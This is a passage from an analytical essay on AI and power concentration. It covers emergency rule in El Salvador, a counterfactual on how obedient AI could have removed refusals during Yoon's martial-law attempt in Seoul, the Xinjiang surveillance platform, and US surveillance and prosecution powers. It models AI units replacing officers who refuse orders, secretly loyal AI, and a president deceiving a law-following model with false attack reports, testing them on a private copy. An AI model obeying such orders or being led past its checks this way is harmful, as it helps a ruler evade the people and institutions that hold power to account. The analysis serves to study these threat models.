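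Most Salvadorans supported emergency rule. The official murder rate fell from about 38 per 100,000 people in 2019 to 1.9 in 2024, though critics point out that the official count leaves out some killings and that the decline began before the emergency. Bukele won about 85% of the vote in 2024, and polls have regularly shown approval above 80%. Those polls may overstate his support, because in a 2025 survey by the Central American University in San Salvador, a majority thought that people who criticised him or his government could suffer for it.

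In July 2025 the Assembly voted 57 to 3 to allow unlimited presidential re-election. It also lengthened the presidential term from five years to six, abolished the second round of voting and brought the next election forward to 2027. Earlier that year it had removed the rule that a newly elected legislature must confirm any constitutional amendment, so one legislature could amend the constitution before voters had a chance to replace it.

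El Salvador is a clear case of backsliding, and it shows that emergency rule can last for years with very little AI. Bukele gained control of the courts and legislature before declaring the emergency, whereas Yoon declared martial law while the Assembly could still reject it. El Salvador also supports the claim by critics of government projects that a power grab from inside government would be more lasting, because the gradual legal route gave opponents no single night on which to resist. But Bukele has not yet had to govern without public support. He still needs police officers, soldiers and guards to enforce the emergency, and they might become less willing if most of their relatives and neighbours turned against him. AI would make the greatest difference to a ruler who had lost public support and could no longer rely on them.

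### Which refusals could AI have removed?

As president, Yoon had an advantage that no company chief executive has. He deployed more than 1,700 troops in one night without having to persuade their commanders to recognise his authority. But the people who slowed the troops down did very different jobs, some of which would be much easier to automate than others.

| Who slowed the plan | Could AI have done the job? | What the AI would probably have to obey |
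|---|---|---|
| The officer controlling Seoul's airspace | Yes. Much of the work is checking requests against rules. | Flight rules, perhaps with an override for senior commanders |
| Military lawyers | Partly. AI can write legal advice, but a commander can ignore it. | The constitution and the Martial Law Act, or the command's own interpretation of them |
| The police and intelligence chiefs | Yes for tracing people, but officers would still have to arrest them. | The president or the head of the agency, perhaps subject to a warrant |
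| Officers who passed on or held back orders | Yes for sending the orders. Judging conditions at the scene is harder. | The chain of command, with the president at the top |
| Soldiers inside the Assembly | Not yet. Robots would have to get through barricades and carry people out alive. | The commander-in-chief and the rules on using force |
| Assembly staff and citizens | No. They did not work for Yoon. | Not applicable |

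A president could therefore automate several of the jobs in which people refused to cooperate, long before robots could replace soldiers. Without Colonel Kim's 40-minute delay, the helicopters would have arrived at about 11 p.m., two hours before the vote. The arrest squads caught nobody, but an AI system that traced phones on request might have led them to the Assembly's speaker and the opposition leader before the two politicians reached the building.

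The effect would depend on the airspace system's instructions. If it had followed only its flight rules, it would have refused an unexplained flight, as Kim did, and no threat from a superior could have changed its answer. If a senior commander could have overridden those rules, the helicopters would have had clearance within seconds. Designers would need to decide in advance whether to allow an override, and at that point one for emergencies would sound quite reasonable.

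A system told to follow the law in general would have had a harder task. At 10:46 p.m. the president had just used a power the constitution gives him, and nobody had yet ordered soldiers to drag legislators out. Judges needed months to decide what the declaration amounted to, and Cho's lawyers are still arguing about what a colonel could have known. Kim asked what the flight was for and refused it when he got no proper answer, so he did not have to resolve these questions. Narrow rules like this may be a more dependable safeguard than a law-following AI that has to decide immediately whether a president is attempting a coup.

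The staff and citizens at the doors are the only group that no government could replace with machines, but they relied on the soldiers' restraint. Fire extinguishers and furniture delayed the soldiers because they were trying to avoid violence, and would not have delayed machines that were prepared to injure people.

### An illustrative calculation

As an illustration, suppose a president needs ten units to obey him, and each independently obeys with a probability of 0.8. His chance of success is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If AI that always obeys replaces seven of the units, only three can refuse, and his chance rises to 0.8³, or about 51%.

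The calculation assumes that one refusal ruins the plan. If any eight of the ten units were enough, the president would already have a 68% chance of success with human units, and AI would raise it to 99%. Yoon's plan was between these two cases, because he could manage without the First Corps but not without soldiers willing to clear the chamber.

The assumption that soldiers decide independently is the less realistic one, because they try to join whichever side they expect to win. Davidson told AXRP that plotters sometimes exploit this by gathering the senior generals, announcing that everyone present supports the coup, and waiting to see whether anyone objects. If no one does, each general concludes that the others have agreed.

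A simple model of this has two kinds of night. On two nights in three, the president looks likely to win, and each unit obeys with probability 0.95. On the rest, he looks likely to lose, and the probability falls to 0.5. The average is still 0.8. At the extreme, all the units follow the same signal, so either all obey or all refuse.

| Assumption | Ten human units | Three human units and seven obedient AI units |
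|---|---|---|
| All ten must obey, and they decide independently | 11% | 51% |
| Any eight are enough, and they decide independently | 68% | 99% |
| All ten must obey, on two kinds of night | 40% | 61% |
| All ten must obey, and the human units all decide alike | 80% | 80% |

When human decisions are correlated, the president has a better chance without AI and gains less from adding it. If they are perfectly correlated, AI adds nothing, because the three remaining human units refuse on exactly the nights when all ten would have. The first calculation therefore overstates how much protection ten separate units provide, and probably how much of it AI would remove.

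But AI could also change what the human units expect. If the seven AI units moved immediately, the three human units might conclude that the president had already won. If each one's probability of obeying rose from 0.8 to 0.95, he would succeed about 86% of the time. The reverse happened in Seoul, where anyone with a phone could watch staff holding off special forces. Yoon's side seems to have understood this danger, since the decree put the media under military control and officials discussed cutting power to some outlets. A president with obedient machines who could also stop the broadcasts would be far more likely to convince the remaining soldiers that resistance was hopeless.

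Popularity can have a similar effect without any machines. If each of ten human units obeys with a probability of 0.99, a plan that needs all ten succeeds about 90% of the time. El Salvador, where police arrested alleged gang members with strong public approval, was closer to this case than Seoul, where soldiers had to confront their own legislators on live television.

Suppose that developers build the seven AI units to refuse unlawful orders. If they always do so, a plan that needs all ten units cannot succeed. But seven copies of one model are likely to make the same mistake. Suppose a false report of a terrorist attack has a 10% chance of deceiving the model, in which case all seven copies obey. The president then succeeds about 5% of the time, roughly half his chance with ten independent human units. If the chance of deceiving the model is above about 21%, the AI is a weaker check than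 the seven people it replaced, even though each of them would have obeyed four times out of five. The president could also test the false report on a private copy of the model beforehand. Buying from several suppliers, the remedy against someone like Reeves, would help here only if the suppliers' models had different weaknesses.

A model that refuses too readily would also be dangerous, because South Korea has a hostile neighbour with nuclear weapons and may one day need martial law for its proper purpose. The judges who convicted Yoon declined to treat every unlawful declaration of martial law as insurrection because they did not want to deter a president from commanding the army when the country was in imminent danger. A military could not accept AI that stopped working whenever a president declared an emergency, but it could accept AI that kept defending the border and refused to act against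 the legislature. However, a president who wanted to get around that limit would have every reason to claim that the enemy was already inside the legislature.

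## AI policing in China: what surveillance adds to a state that already holds every other power

The Chinese Communist Party has ruled China since 1949 and controls the army, the police and the courts. President Xi Jinping abolished the term limits on his office in March 2018 without needing AI. China therefore offers little evidence on how AI might help someone seize power, but it does offer some on whether AI helps a government keep it. In the western region of Xinjiang, the authorities have used software in a campaign of mass detention against Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims, who number about 13 million. Police elsewhere in China have bought facial recognition on a large scale.

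### From an electricity meter to a police visit

One of the main surveillance systems in Xinjiang is the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. It gathers information about residents, picks out people whose behaviour looks unusual and sends officials to investigate them. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) examines the phone app that police and other officials use to connect to it. The organisation obtained a November 2017 version of the app and had Cure53, a security company in Berlin, reverse engineer it. They had no password and never connected to the live system, so they could see the app's instructions to officers but not how the central computers analysed the data.

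Much of the data comes from machines. Cameras, some with facial recognition, record people in public, and "wifi sniffers" pick up the identifying addresses of phones and computers. The platform also draws on checkpoints, electricity use, petrol stations and, apparently, parcel deliveries. Officials collect the rest in person. Since 2014 the regional authorities have sent 200,000 employees of government agencies, state companies and public institutions to visit residents regularly. The app prompts officials to record details such as a person's height, blood type, car colour and political affiliation, and the system links them to the person's identity card number. In the same campaign, the authorities took DNA samples, fingerprints and iris scans from all residents aged 12 to 65.

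The platform then looks for irregularities. Much of it seemed to run on simple conditional rules. If someone drives a car registered to another person, for example, the system tells officers to investigate the driver. Using too much electricity or leaving one's registered district without police permission could also trigger a flag. The app listed 36 types of people for special attention, including those who had given up their smartphones, avoided their neighbours and seldom used the front door, or collected money for a mosque "with enthusiasm". It treated 51 internet tools, including WhatsApp, as suspicious.

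An officer receives a flag as an "investigative mission". If someone was flagged for staying abroad too long, the officer questions them or their family about the trip and any contacts overseas. If the traveller is present, the officer also searches their phone for suspicious content. The officer then fills in a form and records any grounds for suspicion.

The authorities also used the system to generate lists of people for officials to consider detaining. Official documents stated that those "who ought to be taken, should be taken". The government was holding up to a million people in political education camps, according to estimates that Human Rights Watch considers credible. Detainees had no right to a lawyer, and many had committed no crime under Chinese law.

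Other residents faced milder restrictions, such as house arrest or a ban on leaving their district, entering public places or going abroad. The platform sent real-time warnings to checkpoints, where the people it named could be stopped. Under Mao, the government made almost everyone stay where they were registered. The software let officials control selected people that tightly again while other workers still travelled to their jobs. Selective control may be easier to keep up for decades, because it does less damage to the economy that pays for the police.

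### Why crude flags were enough

None of this required very advanced AI. A rule about electricity use cannot distinguish a bomb workshop from a home with a new heater, and Human Rights Watch suspected that the platform was less sophisticated than officials claimed. Where courts are independent, police who detained people on such evidence would have to release many of them. In Xinjiang, the police did not have to persuade a judge, so they faced few consequences when a flag was wrong. Many, perhaps all, of the surveillance practices appear to break Chinese law, but the police ministry answers only to the party.

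Accurate flags are of little use if nobody acts on them. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) describes a tax department that used a model to find fraudulent firms. Inspectors confirmed that the flagged firms did not exist, but the department followed up slowly and inconsistently because it had no clear process for doing so. In Xinjiang the flags were much cruder, but the state had large numbers of visiting officials and police who could detain people.

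Similar software exists in democracies. In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) compare the platform with five other systems, including number-plate readers in the United States and facial recognition vans in Britain. They found the same features enabling authoritarian practices in both democracies and autocracies, though in different combinations, when they had expected the features to differ greatly. For example, officials used centralised administrative data for law enforcement, and users ignored procedures meant to keep a human in charge. Systems that the executive controlled directly, especially in security and military bodies, often escaped formal oversight.

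The study covered a small sample of six systems, limited to those with enough public information in English. But its findings suggest that a democracy can't rely on the design of its software for protection. A president who wanted a platform like Xinjiang's could probably buy most of the parts, but would find it harder to stop judges, legislators and journalists from interfering with its use.

### Did facial recognition reduce unrest?

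The phone app shows how the platform worked, but not whether it made the government more secure. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) come closer to answering that question for China as a whole in *AI-tocracy*. These economists took records of 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 from a database of world news. They then searched almost three million government contracts for purchases from facial recognition AI companies, and found about 28,000 by police and other public security agencies.

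They first looked at how officials react to unrest, following each prefecture (an administrative area below the province) over time and allowing for changes that affected the whole country. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, or roughly 18 incidents, security agencies' purchases of facial recognition rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. That is roughly 0.7 more contracts, compared with an average of 1.7 per quarter.

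A fast-growing city might have both more protests and more police spending without one causing the other. To rule this out, Beraja and colleagues used local weather, which affects whether people go out to protest but should not otherwise affect what the police buy. Unrest attributed to the weather had a larger effect, of 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations. This estimate depends partly on how the procedure randomly divides the data, and the median over 100 repetitions was 0.24, close to the simpler result.

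Agencies also bought more surveillance cameras after unrest. A year after police departments bought facial recognition, they were hiring fewer officers, and a larger share of recruits went into desk jobs.

Agencies bought most where there had been unrest, which made it harder to tell whether the purchases worked. The economists therefore looked at periods when the weather favoured protest. Unrest tended to rise at such times, but rose less in prefectures whose security agencies had already bought more facial recognition. A one-standard-deviation increase in facial recognition reduced the weather's effect on unrest by about a quarter. A similar increase in facial recognition and cameras together reduced it by about half, while cameras alone made no clear difference.

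Facial recognition bought by bodies such as hospitals, schools and public banks had no detectable effect on unrest. This is evidence against the most obvious objection, that well-run prefectures might have both newer technology and fewer protests. Police hiring and local leaders' chances of promotion did not explain the result either.

This second finding is less certain than the first. In two of the four versions of the main test, it was significant only at the 10% level. Unlike the weather, the purchases were not effectively random, so other measures that police took at the same time may account for part of the effect. Censorship could also distort a count based on news reports, although the results were similar for protests, demands and threats, which censors may not treat alike. The main analysis also leaves out provincial government contracts, which made up almost 40% of the total in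 Xinjiang. The study is therefore better evidence about ordinary Chinese policing than about the Xinjiang platform.

A fall in local protests doesn't necessarily make a regime last longer. The party had been in power for more than six decades before these purchases began, and Beraja and colleagues do not claim that its stability rests mainly on AI. Sania and colleagues conclude from earlier research on autocracies that such regimes last by combining pre-emptive repression with subtler methods, such as propaganda and institutions that only appear to hold rulers to account. Rulers also share power with elites to keep them loyal. Facial recognition helps with the repression, but it would probably do little to help a leader whose generals had turned against him.

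The study identifies one way the technology could help a regime last. After firms won their first security contract in a prefecture with recent unrest, they produced about ten more software products over two years, an increase of 49%. Some were for commercial customers, and the firms became three times as likely to start exporting. Spending on repression therefore helped to create better AI, which the police could then buy. Beraja and colleagues warn that this cycle could break down, for instance if entrepreneurs feared that the state would take their companies.

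All of this evidence concerns the AI of the 2010s, which could recognize faces but not follow a conversation. A language model could read officers' reports, compare a family's answers from several visits and suggest the next questions. It could also read a whole population's messages far more cheaply than human censors could. Bullock and colleagues expect AGI to automate decisions that officials now make at their own discretion, and fear this could entrench authoritarian practices. In Xinjiang, one such decision is whether a family with a high electricity bill is dangerous. A model that made fewer mistakes would be better for most innocent families, but would also free officers to concentrate on the government's real opponents.

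### Rulers and the people who guard them

Autocrats have to worry about their own police and soldiers as well as the public. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) examines how people could lose influence over society as AI takes over their work. The paper describes two ways a government's dependence on its security forces restrains it. If the government antagonises those forces too much, or does too much harm to the part of the population it recruits them from, they might overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Officers and whole units can also refuse particular orders.

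Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI would weaken both restraints. It would also weaken the threat of revolution, because the state might predict protests and stop them before they grew. They expect governments to find AI attractive partly because AI that a government can control will not take bribes, build its own power base or object on grounds of conscience.

A government that fears antagonising its soldiers and police officers has good reason to look after their families, but much less reason to spare a minority from which it recruits few of them. In Xinjiang, the authorities found enough willing or frightened people to run a campaign of mass detention without having to replace them with machines. The majority, which supplies most of the recruits, therefore has more protection to lose from automated security forces than a persecuted minority does.

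The app in Xinjiang affected the other restraint, officials' ability to refuse orders, without replacing any of them. It scored officials on how well they completed their tasks, let their superiors monitor them, and logged officers' locations whenever they submitted information. One official lamented that colleagues had worked so hard that their eyes were "tired and reddened". Failing to keep up could be dangerous, because the authorities running the campaign also detained officials they considered disloyal. Those from ethnic minorities were at particular risk.

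In South Korea, several commanders and police chiefs defeated Yoon's plan by obeying him slowly or only in part. That would be much harder if a system assigned each officer a task and recorded whether he completed it. He would have to refuse openly or invent an excuse that his superiors could check. Davidson and colleagues worry mainly about machines that replace soldiers and officials, but a government can make human officers more obedient with far simpler technology.

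The officers in Xinjiang kept some discretion because they still had to judge whether a person seemed suspicious. An officer who felt sorry for a family could report that nothing was wrong. Human Rights Watch had no access to the completed forms, so it could not tell how often this happened. An automated interviewer would remove that possibility unless its designers built in some leniency.

### Could AI make an autocracy less secure?

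Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the longer term. His argument concerns AI agents that act on their own and can cross borders and multiply. An authoritarian state cannot frighten these agents, because it cannot try or imprison them. It cannot inspire them either, because they can only imitate loyalty to the party.

His last reason is economic. A government without real elections depends on growth to justify its rule, but AI could produce growth while leaving many people without work. The regime would then have more disaffected citizens and outdated methods of managing them.

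Veitch is a legal theorist, and his argument rests on reasoning, not data. He puts too much weight on punishment, because governments do not control software by threatening it. They can test it, retrain it or switch it off, and loyalty is irrelevant to whether a facial recognition system can match a face. His argument is stronger for the autonomous systems that a ruler would need to replace police and soldiers altogether. The ruler would replace officers who might rebel with machines whose behaviour he might not be able to predict, and someone like Reeves in the Project Prometheus scenario might have built them. A cautious autocrat may therefore prefer software that supervises human officers, which would leave him dependent on those officers.

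False information is a more ordinary danger. Officials scored by an app have a reason to fill in every box, whether or not the information is true. The platform had some checks, such as flagging homes where officials had not recorded the electricity meter number or where the number of residents did not match the reported figure. Such checks can find a missing entry, but they can't uncover what people really think, and people's messages reveal less about their opinions the more they fear surveillance. Many former residents told Human Rights Watch that they avoided saying anything of substance to relatives or neighbours, or on social media. One man who had left the region said that people did not know which apps and websites were illegal.

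Rulers can also learn from protests. Beraja and colleagues mention an argument that news of local unrest helps the central government learn things that only local officials know. If police use AI to prevent protests, the central government loses this warning, but the grievances remain. A regime might then look stable for years and be badly unprepared for a crisis.

Repression also needs money and labour. Human Rights Watch thought it unclear how long the authorities could sustain so many visits and interviews, though it expected them to automate some of the work. The fall in police hiring after purchases of facial recognition suggests that AI can save labour, but the state still has to pay for the cameras, the camps and the guards. A long recession would make this harder and give people more reason to protest, so AI would have to save a great deal of money before a ruler could ignore the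 economy.

### The same software in a company's hands

Companies supplied much of the technology in Xinjiang. A subsidiary of China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, a state-owned military contractor, supplied the platform, and another company in the group developed the app. The app used maps from Baidu and facial recognition from Face++, both Chinese technology businesses. Thermo Fisher Scientific, an American company, supplied the Xinjiang police with some of their DNA sequencers, but announced in February 2019 that it would stop selling them there.

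If one of these companies had kept the software for its own use, it could have written similar rules to flag unusual customers, but it could not have taken DNA from everyone aged 12 to 65 or set up checkpoints on public roads. Residents could have turned its employees away at the door, whereas Human Rights Watch found no evidence that families could refuse the officials' visits. If the company had decided that someone was a threat, it would have had to ask the police to act.

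A company could do more by exploiting the police's dependence on its product. If it secretly altered the product's rules, it could send officers after its critics or keep its friends off the detention lists. Officers who already had to investigate people for using the wrong door would probably not question one more name. This is a small-scale version of the danger from secretly loyal AI, and it is greatest where no court examines why the police detained someone. But the company would run a serious risk. Beraja and colleagues point out that even China's most successful entrepreneurs have no secure protection against the party for their property, and at times none for their civil rights.

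A chief executive who had taken over a state could try to build a similar platform. The Xinjiang authorities built theirs quickly. The military contractor announced in March 2016 that it had won a contract for such a system, and by February 2017 one county was training officials to use the app. But the authorities already had decades of residence records, an identity card for every citizen, an obedient police force and officials who had been visiting homes since 2014. The chief executive would inherit the records and the cards, but he could not build the platform as quickly as a head of state could until the police and the officials accepted him. That would give his opponents more time to organise.

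## Surveillance, prosecution and emergency statutes in the United States: legal powers limited by staff

Police in Xinjiang could detain people on a weak software flag because no judge would release them. Judges can rule against an American president, but he also has more legal power than his officials have time to use. Davidson and colleagues argue that cheap AI labour could do the work those officials have no time for, letting him watch more of the population and enforce the law selectively against his opponents. They call this "increased state capacity" and list it among the ways AI could speed up democratic backsliding.

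Selective enforcement is probably the greater danger. A government that suddenly enforced every law against everyone would anger its own voters, who could demand the laws' repeal. Enforcing them only against opponents would anger far fewer people. Forethought warns that cheap data processing could allow the prosecution of political enemies on an unprecedented scale. This would require no new legislation, so Congress would not get to vote on it.

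### Searching foreigners' messages for Americans

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress added in 2008, let intelligence agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American communications companies without a court order for each target. The agencies had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), an article by the anoni.net community. They still have to ration their staff, and *2026 ASTR for CY2025* (2026), the intelligence director's annual statistical report, explains that officials must match each target to a government list of priorities meant to help them allocate "finite resources".

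When a target writes to an American, the agencies collect the American's messages too. The FBI can then search the collection for that American without a warrant. *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*, a government fact sheet, lists 119,383 such searches in 2022, 57,094 in 2023, 5,518 in 2024 and 7,413 in 2025.

The fall followed a scandal over improper searches. A surveillance court opinion unsealed in 2023 described more than 278,000 of them, according to *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill*, by the pseudonymous newsletter writer Locke Step. They covered people arrested during the George Floyd protests, suspects in the January 6 attack on the Capitol and 19,000 donors to one congressional campaign. In April 2024 Congress put tighter rules into law. Under these rules, ODNI says, an FBI employee must write a justification for each search of this kind and get a supervisor or lawyer to approve it,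 and the Justice Department must audit every one within 180 days. Searches involving political, media or religious figures and groups receive extra oversight, according to the Congressional Research Service.

Having one named person give a reason for a search and another accept it probably deters searches more than the paperwork does. The FBI could have staffed the paperwork. At half an hour each, justifications for all its searches in 2022 would have taken about 60,000 hours, or a year's work for some 33 people. The deterrent would survive if AI drafted the justifications, but not if AI also approved them.

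The official figures may also miss some searches. Homeland Security Newswire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* describes press reports of an unpublished ruling, in which a court reportedly criticised agencies for using filters to pick out Americans' messages without logging this as a search. The practice was therefore left out of the audits and the annual count. The FBI's director, Kash Patel, has told Congress that the bureau's searches are more than 99% compliant. AI could make this undercount worse, because a model that read the whole collection and reported suspicious conversations might find many Americans without anyone typing in a name.

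Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, but collection continued. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that orders already in force remain valid until they run out, and the surveillance court had reportedly approved a year of collection in March. The Brennan Center for Justice calculates that the agencies can continue until 17 March 2027. Companies that refuse to cooperate risk fines of $250,000 a day, according to Michigan Public (2026). Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* reports that in November the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, testified that the lapse had not substantially reduced collection. He still wanted a quick renewal, in case companies began to refuse.

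By early December Congress had not decided whether to renew the law through the annual defence bill, or whether to require a warrant for searches about Americans. KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026) quotes Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, who told Congress that requiring a separate warrant for information the government had already collected would be a mistake. Some judges disagree. Locke Step cites a 2019 ruling by a federal appeals court that, under the Fourth Amendment, searching such information is a separate event from collecting it. A judge in Brooklyn later found that the FBI had violated the amendment by searching for one US resident's messages without a warrant, though she let prosecutors use the evidence.

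If Congress does nothing, the government will generally need an individual order for each target. An official must swear to the facts, the attorney general must approve the application, and a judge must find probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. The surveillance court has 11 judges. If officials sought an order for every target they had in 2025, each judge would receive about 87 applications a day, including weekends. AI could write the applications, but the judges would still have to decide them. In practice, many targets would fail the legal test, and officials would look for another route. Republican committee chairmen Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley have already urged the administration to draft an executive order to fill the gap if necessary.

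### Buying data instead of demanding it

The government can sometimes avoid needing a judge's approval by buying data. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to make a phone company hand over a week or more of a customer's location records. But data brokers collect similar information from phone apps and sell it, and federal agencies have taken the view that they may buy it like any other customer. In 2023 the Homeland Security Department's inspector general found that three of the department's agencies had used purchased location data without completing the required privacy reviews. The House passed a bill in 2024 to ban most such purchases without a warrant, but the Senate did not take it up.

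More than two dozen advocacy groups asked congressional leaders in November 2026 to close this "data broker loophole". Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public, Coalition Says Don't Renew* quotes their letter, which argues that AI is making it "cheaper and easier than ever" to analyse Americans' data and reveal their habits, associations and beliefs. An agency with 20 analysts can make only limited use of a list of where millions of phones spent the night. A model could link those phones to names, jobs, donations and friends, and write a summary for each person.

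An AI company could buy the same data and analyse it just as well, so a government has an advantage only in acting on the results.

### Five thousand crimes and a few thousand prosecutors

Federal prosecutors have almost complete discretion over whom to charge, and they have many offences to choose from. The Heritage Foundation and the Mercatus Center used a computer-assisted count to estimate that the US Code contained 5,199 federal crimes in 2019, not counting the many more in regulations. The US attorneys' offices, which bring most federal cases, employ between 5,000 and 6,000 assistant prosecutors for a country of more than 330 million people, and some of them do only civil work. According to the Pew Research Center, federal courts closed the cases of 71,954 criminal defendants in the 2022 fiscal year, or about 13 per prosecutor.

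In a speech to federal prosecutors in 1940, Attorney General Robert Jackson warned of the danger of "picking the man and then searching the law books" for an offence. That search used to take a team of investigators months for each person. A language model with someone's tax returns, emails and travel records could check them against every federal crime in an afternoon. Some of the matches would be wrong, but a prosecutor needs only one charge that a grand jury will accept.

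Courts offer defendants little protection against selective charging. Under *United States v. Armstrong* (1996), a defendant who alleges it must first produce some evidence that prosecutors did not charge similar people. Without that evidence, the defendant usually has no right to see the government's files, where the evidence would be. AI could in theory help defendants by comparing thousands of past cases, if the records were public.

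Two prosecutions in 2025 show that prosecutors can still hinder a case the president wants. Erik Siebert, the US attorney in eastern Virginia, left office under pressure in September after his office doubted the evidence against Letitia James, New York's attorney general, and James Comey, a former FBI director. President Trump had publicly demanded that the Justice Department act against both. To replace Siebert, he chose Lindsey Halligan, who had never prosecuted a case. She presented the charges against Comey to the grand jury herself and was the only prosecutor to sign the indictment. She then obtained an indictment of James. The defendants denied the charges, and the department said the cases were justified.

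In November a judge dismissed both cases because Halligan's appointment was unlawful. In December two grand juries declined to re-indict James. AI might have solved Halligan's first problem, a shortage of willing colleagues, by doing the research and drafting for dozens of such cases, but it would not have changed the decisions of the judge or the grand jurors.

The president controls only federal prosecutors. State and local prosecutors bring the great majority of American criminal cases, and most of them answer to their own voters.

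### Emergency powers and the National Guard

The National Emergencies Act of 1976 lets a president declare an emergency but does not define one. A declaration gives him access to special powers in many other statutes. The Brennan Center counted 123 of these powers in 2018 and has since counted more than 130. One lets him close or take over radio stations. Congress can end an emergency by joint resolution, but the president can veto it, so in practice his opponents need two-thirds of both chambers. Jimmy Carter declared an emergency over the Iranian hostage crisis in 1979, and presidents have renewed it every year since.

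Some of these powers need little more than a signature, but a shortage of staff limits the use of others. For example, before the Treasury freezes someone's assets under emergency sanctions, its officials have to assemble a file on that person. AI could assemble thousands of these files. It could also search the statutes for forgotten powers.

Courts can limit the use of emergency statutes. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that one of the main ones, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, did not authorise the tariffs Trump had imposed under it. The same day, he announced a replacement tariff under a different law.

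Separate laws govern the use of soldiers at home. The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 makes it a crime to enforce the law with the armed forces unless the Constitution or Congress allows it. It does not cover National Guard troops under a state governor's command. The main exception is the Insurrection Act, which lets a president send troops when a state asks for help, or without the state's consent when he considers that unrest has made it impracticable to enforce federal law through the courts. George H. W. Bush used it in 1992, at California's request, during the Los Angeles riots. The Supreme Court held in 1827, under an earlier version of the law, that the president alone decides whether the emergency exists. Later courts have left some room to review whether a president acted in bad faith, but it is unclear how much.

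Trump did not invoke the Insurrection Act in 2025. He relied on a narrower statute that allows a president to take control of the Guard when he is "unable with the regular forces" to execute federal law. The cases that followed went in different directions:

- *Los Angeles.* In June 2025 Trump sent about 4,000 Guard troops and 700 marines after protests against immigration raids. An appeals court let him keep control of the Guard for the time being. In September Judge Charles Breyer ruled that the troops had violated the Posse Comitatus Act by acting as police. Only about 300 of them were still there.
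- *Portland.* Judge Karin Immergut blocked the deployment in October and, after a trial, made her order permanent in November.
- *Chicago.* Judge April Perry blocked the deployment in October, before it had properly begun. On 23 December the Supreme Court refused to lift her order. It read "regular forces" as probably meaning the military, so that the statute applies only where the military could lawfully enforce the law to begin with.
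- *Washington, D.C.* The president commands the capital's Guard directly. Judge Jia Cobb ruled against its deployment in November, but an appeals court allowed the troops to stay while the case continued.

Eight days after the Supreme Court's decision, Trump said he was withdrawing the National Guard from Chicago, Los Angeles and Portland. The ruling was provisional and did not limit the president's powers under the Insurrection Act. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who agreed with the outcome, said the ruling might lead presidents to use the regular military more often.

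AI would add less to these powers than to surveillance or prosecution. Trump sent one soldier for every 2,100 of Los Angeles County's about ten million people. That was enough to guard federal buildings and accompany some raids, but not to control the county. AI could direct the soldiers, but until robots can replace them, a president who wants to occupy several large cities will need a great many people willing to do it.

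### Immigration enforcement

Federal agencies use AI to find people most openly in immigration enforcement. In April 2025 Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) awarded the software company Palantir a contract of about $30 million for a system called ImmigrationOS. According to the contract documents, it helps officials choose whom to arrest, follow each case to deportation and see who has left the country voluntarily. The Department of Homeland Security's 2025 inventory of its AI uses includes a facial recognition app, Mobile Fortify, which officers use in the street, and a language model that summarises tips from the public.

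Conventional data matching may matter as much. ICE asked the Internal Revenue Service for the addresses of about 1.28 million people, and in August 2025 the agency supplied around 47,000. Taxpayers had given those addresses under a law that strictly protects tax information. In November Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly halted the sharing while the case continued. The transfer closely resembles the reuse of administrative data that Sania and colleagues describe. They also point out that when several agencies and companies each run part of a system, it is hard to hold any of them responsible.

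The State Department has used similar methods to monitor speech. Axios reported in March 2025 that the department planned to have AI review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of foreign students for apparent support of Hamas. In September Judge William Young ruled that the government's policy of arresting and deporting noncitizens for pro-Palestinian advocacy violated the First Amendment. He did not rule on the software, so the review could presumably continue for other purposes.

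The government has addressed its staff shortage by hiring rather than by relying on AI. Congress gave ICE about $75 billion in 2025, and by January 2026 the agency said it had grown from 10,000 officers and agents to 22,000. Software can find an address, but an officer still has to go there. Better software would make each officer more productive, and it would be easiest to abuse if a president chose targets by their politics.

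### What it would cost to read everyone's conversations

Suppose a government wanted an AI model to read everything that 330 million people said or wrote. If each person produced roughly 10,000 words a day, or 13,000 tokens (short pieces of text), the total would be about 4.3 trillion tokens a day. An inexpensive model might cost $0.10 per million tokens and a more capable one $2.

| | Inexpensive model | More capable model |
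|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens | $0.10 | $2 |
| Cost per day | $429,000 | $8.6 million |
| Cost per year | $157 million | $3.1 billion |
| Cost per resident per year | $0.47 | $9.49 |

Congress gave the civilian-led part of the intelligence budget $76.5 billion in 2024, so even the more expensive model would add only about 4%. People could not do this work, because it would take 28 million of them reading 240 words a minute, eight hours a day, seven days a week.

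The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, was probably the most heavily staffed surveillance agency in history relative to population. In 1989 it had about 91,000 full-time employees for 16.4 million people, or one for every 180. Including its roughly 180,000 unofficial informants, it had about one for every 60. The FBI has fewer than 40,000 employees, or about one for every 9,000 Americans. To match the Stasi's ratio of full-time staff to population, the United States would need 1.8 million officers. At $100,000 each, they would cost around $180 billion a year, almost 60 times as much as the more capable model.

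That comparison is too favorable to the AI, because Stasi officers also recruited informants, searched flats and interrogated people. The calculation also leaves out several costs. The largest may be collecting the conversations, since somebody has to install microphones or gain access to phones. At ten cents per hour of audio, transcribing about 65 minutes of speech per person per day would cost $13 billion a year, four times as much as having the better model read the transcripts. Storing the text would be easy, at about 20 terabytes a day, but the recordings would take up far more space.

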